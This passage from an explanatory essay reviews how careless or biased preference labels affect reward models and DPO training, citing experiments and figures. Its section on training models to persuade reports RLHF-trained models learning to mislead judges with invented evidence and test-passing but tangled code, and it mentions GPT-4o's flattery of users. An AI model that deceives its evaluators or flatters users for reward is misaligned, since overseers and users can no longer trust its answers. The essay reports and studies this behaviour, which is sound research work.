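*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones, which is closer to how a careless annotator behaves in the coin-flip model. On RewardBench, a public test for reward models, the trained model scored 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, 75.7% when half were and 53.2% when all were. Random guessing would score about 50%. This suggests that if annotators guessed on half the labels, the reward model would be noticeably worse but still useful.

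Employers may not notice the damage from labelling errors if they only check how often the reward model picks the right answer. *Aligning to Illusions* describes reward models trained on about 160,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. But the average gap between the scores of the two answers in a pair halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller of two models, and 33% for the larger one.

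A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful, because engineers can double all the scores without changing which answer ranks first. It is more worrying that, in the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped. The reward model seems to have relied more on length because it had weaker evidence about quality. Random carelessness can apparently strengthen a shared bias that was already in the data.

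### Experiments with shared errors

Cho, Kim and Kim compared random and biased errors in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026). They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's conversations, swapping some labels at random in one version of the data and to favour shorter answers in another. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly with DPO and with Dr. DPO, a variant designed to tolerate errors.

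| Labels swapped | DPO, random | DPO, length-biased | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, length-biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% | 64.2% | 49.2% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% | 58.8% | 44.9% |

With ordinary DPO, biased swaps in 10% of the pairs did more damage than random swaps in 40%. The figures contain a few points of noise, since DPO did slightly better with 20% biased swaps than with 10%, but the difference between the two kinds of error is much larger. The results for random errors resemble those in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), where DPO's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as random swaps rose from 0% to 40%.

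With random errors, Dr. DPO did better than DPO, but with 20% or more biased swaps it did worse than guessing. Perhaps correct labels that favoured longer answers had begun to resemble the errors. Cho and colleagues' own method gives less weight to pairs whose ranking changes easily when the model is altered slightly. It reached 58.3% with 20% biased swaps, but with 40% it did no better than ordinary DPO.

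Experimental results differ on whether errors on close calls are especially harmful. In *Aligning to Illusions*, reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed which response the smaller reward model scored higher in 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after reversing the labels on the clearest 30%. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close calls did about as much harm as the same number of random errors.

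A likely reason is that Gao and colleagues made labels on close calls less reliable, while the other experiment made all of those labels wrong. An annotator who skims will get some close calls right by luck, but annotators who settle them all by the same rule can teach the model the opposite of what careful people prefer.

### Repairing the labels afterwards

Companies can try to remove errors after collecting the labels. Gao and colleagues discarded close calls, keeping only pairs in which one answer had a high estimated chance of being preferred. A threshold of 80% removed more than half of the data, yet it improved the trained model when the errors were concentrated on close calls. It didn't help with randomly swapped labels, which were just as common in the pairs that remained.

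The test favoured the filter, because the filter used the same scores that defined the right answers, and a company has no such scores. The filter would also discard the two goldfish poems, since only 73% of people prefer the rhyming one. A chatbot trained on the remaining examples might learn much more about spelling than about poetry.

Wang and colleagues keep all the pairs but change how the reward model learns from them. If Δ (delta) is the score of the labelled winner minus the score of the loser, training tries to minimise

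$$-\log\frac{e^{\Delta}+a}{e^{\Delta}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}$$

where ε (epsilon) is the share of labels that the engineers assume someone has swapped. Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training, which reacts most strongly to labels that contradict the model's current scores. If the labelled winner scores four points below the loser, the label pulls on the scores with a force of 0.98 in ordinary training. With ε at 0.2, the force is only 0.05, so the model mostly ignores labels that look badly wrong.

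This worked well in their tests, especially for DPO, where it raised the win rate from 69.8% to 85.6% with 40% of labels swapped. But the method assumes that every pair has one right answer and that errors are equally likely in either direction. With ε at 0.2, it would double the one-point gap between the goldfish poems, and at 0.27 or higher it would treat everyone who prefers the looser poem as mistaken.

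The method also can't detect a habit that annotators share. In the earlier example, the longer answer gets 56% of the labels because some annotators always choose it. Setting ε to 0.2 would widen its undeserved lead from 0.24 points to 0.41.

### Disagreement and error

Wang and colleagues, citing Gao and colleagues, say that usually 20% to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. The estimate is based on rates of disagreement. Gao and colleagues list 19% to 37% for human judgements on a chatbot test called MT-Bench, but most of their other figures are for AI judges and reward models. Those range from 15% to about 41%. A reward model that disagrees with a reference label may have misjudged the answer, so its disagreement rate is weak evidence of how careful the human labellers were.

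The same rate of disagreement between people can have very different causes. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that the researchers who made Anthropic's conversation dataset agreed with its annotators 63% of the time. That rate would result if everyone judged carefully but each pair of responses split opinion about 75 to 25. It would also result if every pair had one obviously better response, the researchers judged carefully, and the annotators chose at random on about three-quarters of the pairs.

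*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives an example of labelling disagreement that did not come from carelessness. In one experiment, a program drew 300,000 labels using the Bradley-Terry formula, and by chance 33.6% of them favoured the lower-scoring answer. The trained models still followed the trend that the paper's theory predicts, although the fit was slightly worse. The paper suggests that more comparisons may be needed to average out the noise.

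People may also disagree for reasons that a developer should know about. *Aligning to Illusions* cites research in which preferences diverged for systematic reasons in more than 30% of examples. For example, a summary that pleases a lawyer may omit the explanation a teenager needs. If a developer records only the majority's choice, it can't learn that the right answer depends on the reader.

Some labels may not reflect a firm preference. When researchers secretly swapped the choices of 50 paid participants, the participants missed 91% of the swaps and often justified an answer they hadn't chosen. They saw only the swapped answer while writing their justification, so they couldn't compare it with the one they had chosen. The result shows that people don't reliably remember or defend their choices, though they may have chosen carefully.

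### Training models to persuade

Labelling errors are especially harmful if the model learns to cause them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then paid people to judge whether the results were correct, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program.

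After training, the judges approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was hardly more likely to be correct. They approved 65% of wrong answers from one version of the question-answering model, up from 41% before training, and 48% of wrong programs, up from 30%. The models had learned to support wrong answers with convincing invented evidence and to write tangled programs that passed simple tests.

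Lack of motivation doesn't explain these mistakes. The judges earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes. They made more mistakes on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, even though they spent slightly longer on them. More time would probably have helped them more than a personal stake.

The experiment doesn't directly test training on hurried judgements, because the time limits applied only to these test judges. One question-answering reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and another from users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots. For programming, the researchers imitated human checking by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

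In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a more serious problem. The question-answering reward models never received the story, so they could score how convincing an answer sounded but not whether it was right. The chatbot received only the beginning of the story during training, which didn't contain enough information to answer about 87% of the questions.

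Chandna and colleagues repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave both the chatbot and the reward model the full story and had the chatbot reason before answering. The chatbot's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

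This is good evidence that the original result depended heavily on missing information. But the critics repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't hire human judges, so they can't show whether people found the new model's wrong answers less convincing. The original team told them that limited information is realistic in human evaluation, which is a fair point about some annotation work. For example, a contractor who can't see the shopkeeper's spreadsheet is in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the story.

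Nobody seems to have published a similar test with people judging a current frontier model. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users is a likely example, though OpenAI never isolated the effect of the user ratings. There is weaker evidence that ordinary training on paid annotators' labels also creates this incentive.

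### What carries over to frontier models

The arithmetic of random and shared errors applies to models of any size, but the exact losses in these experiments probably don't. The models had at most a few billion parameters, and many of the labels came from Anthropic's 2022 conversation data. Random errors may harm a frontier model less, as they did the larger reward model in *Aligning to Illusions*. Size protects less against shared errors, because a more capable model may learn the annotators' bias more accurately.

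Label errors matter less where a program checks the result. When a small set of preference labels shapes a rubric or an AI judge, random errors are less likely to average out, and the judge can repeat the annotators' shared mistakes in every score it gives.

Outsiders can't tell how often labelling errors reach the trained model. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of the training that follows a model's initial learning from text. He says contracts often forbid companies to release the data, and nobody outside can check whether a finished model reflects the instructions its annotators received. Laboratories don't normally publish how often annotators agree with one another or with their own earlier labels, how long they spend on each label, or how many labels the company discards.

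Publishing the data can expose mistakes that ordinary checks miss. *Aligning to Illusions* describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used public dataset. People found the bug by reading the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. When they corrected the ratings, the preferred answer changed in nearly half of the examples.
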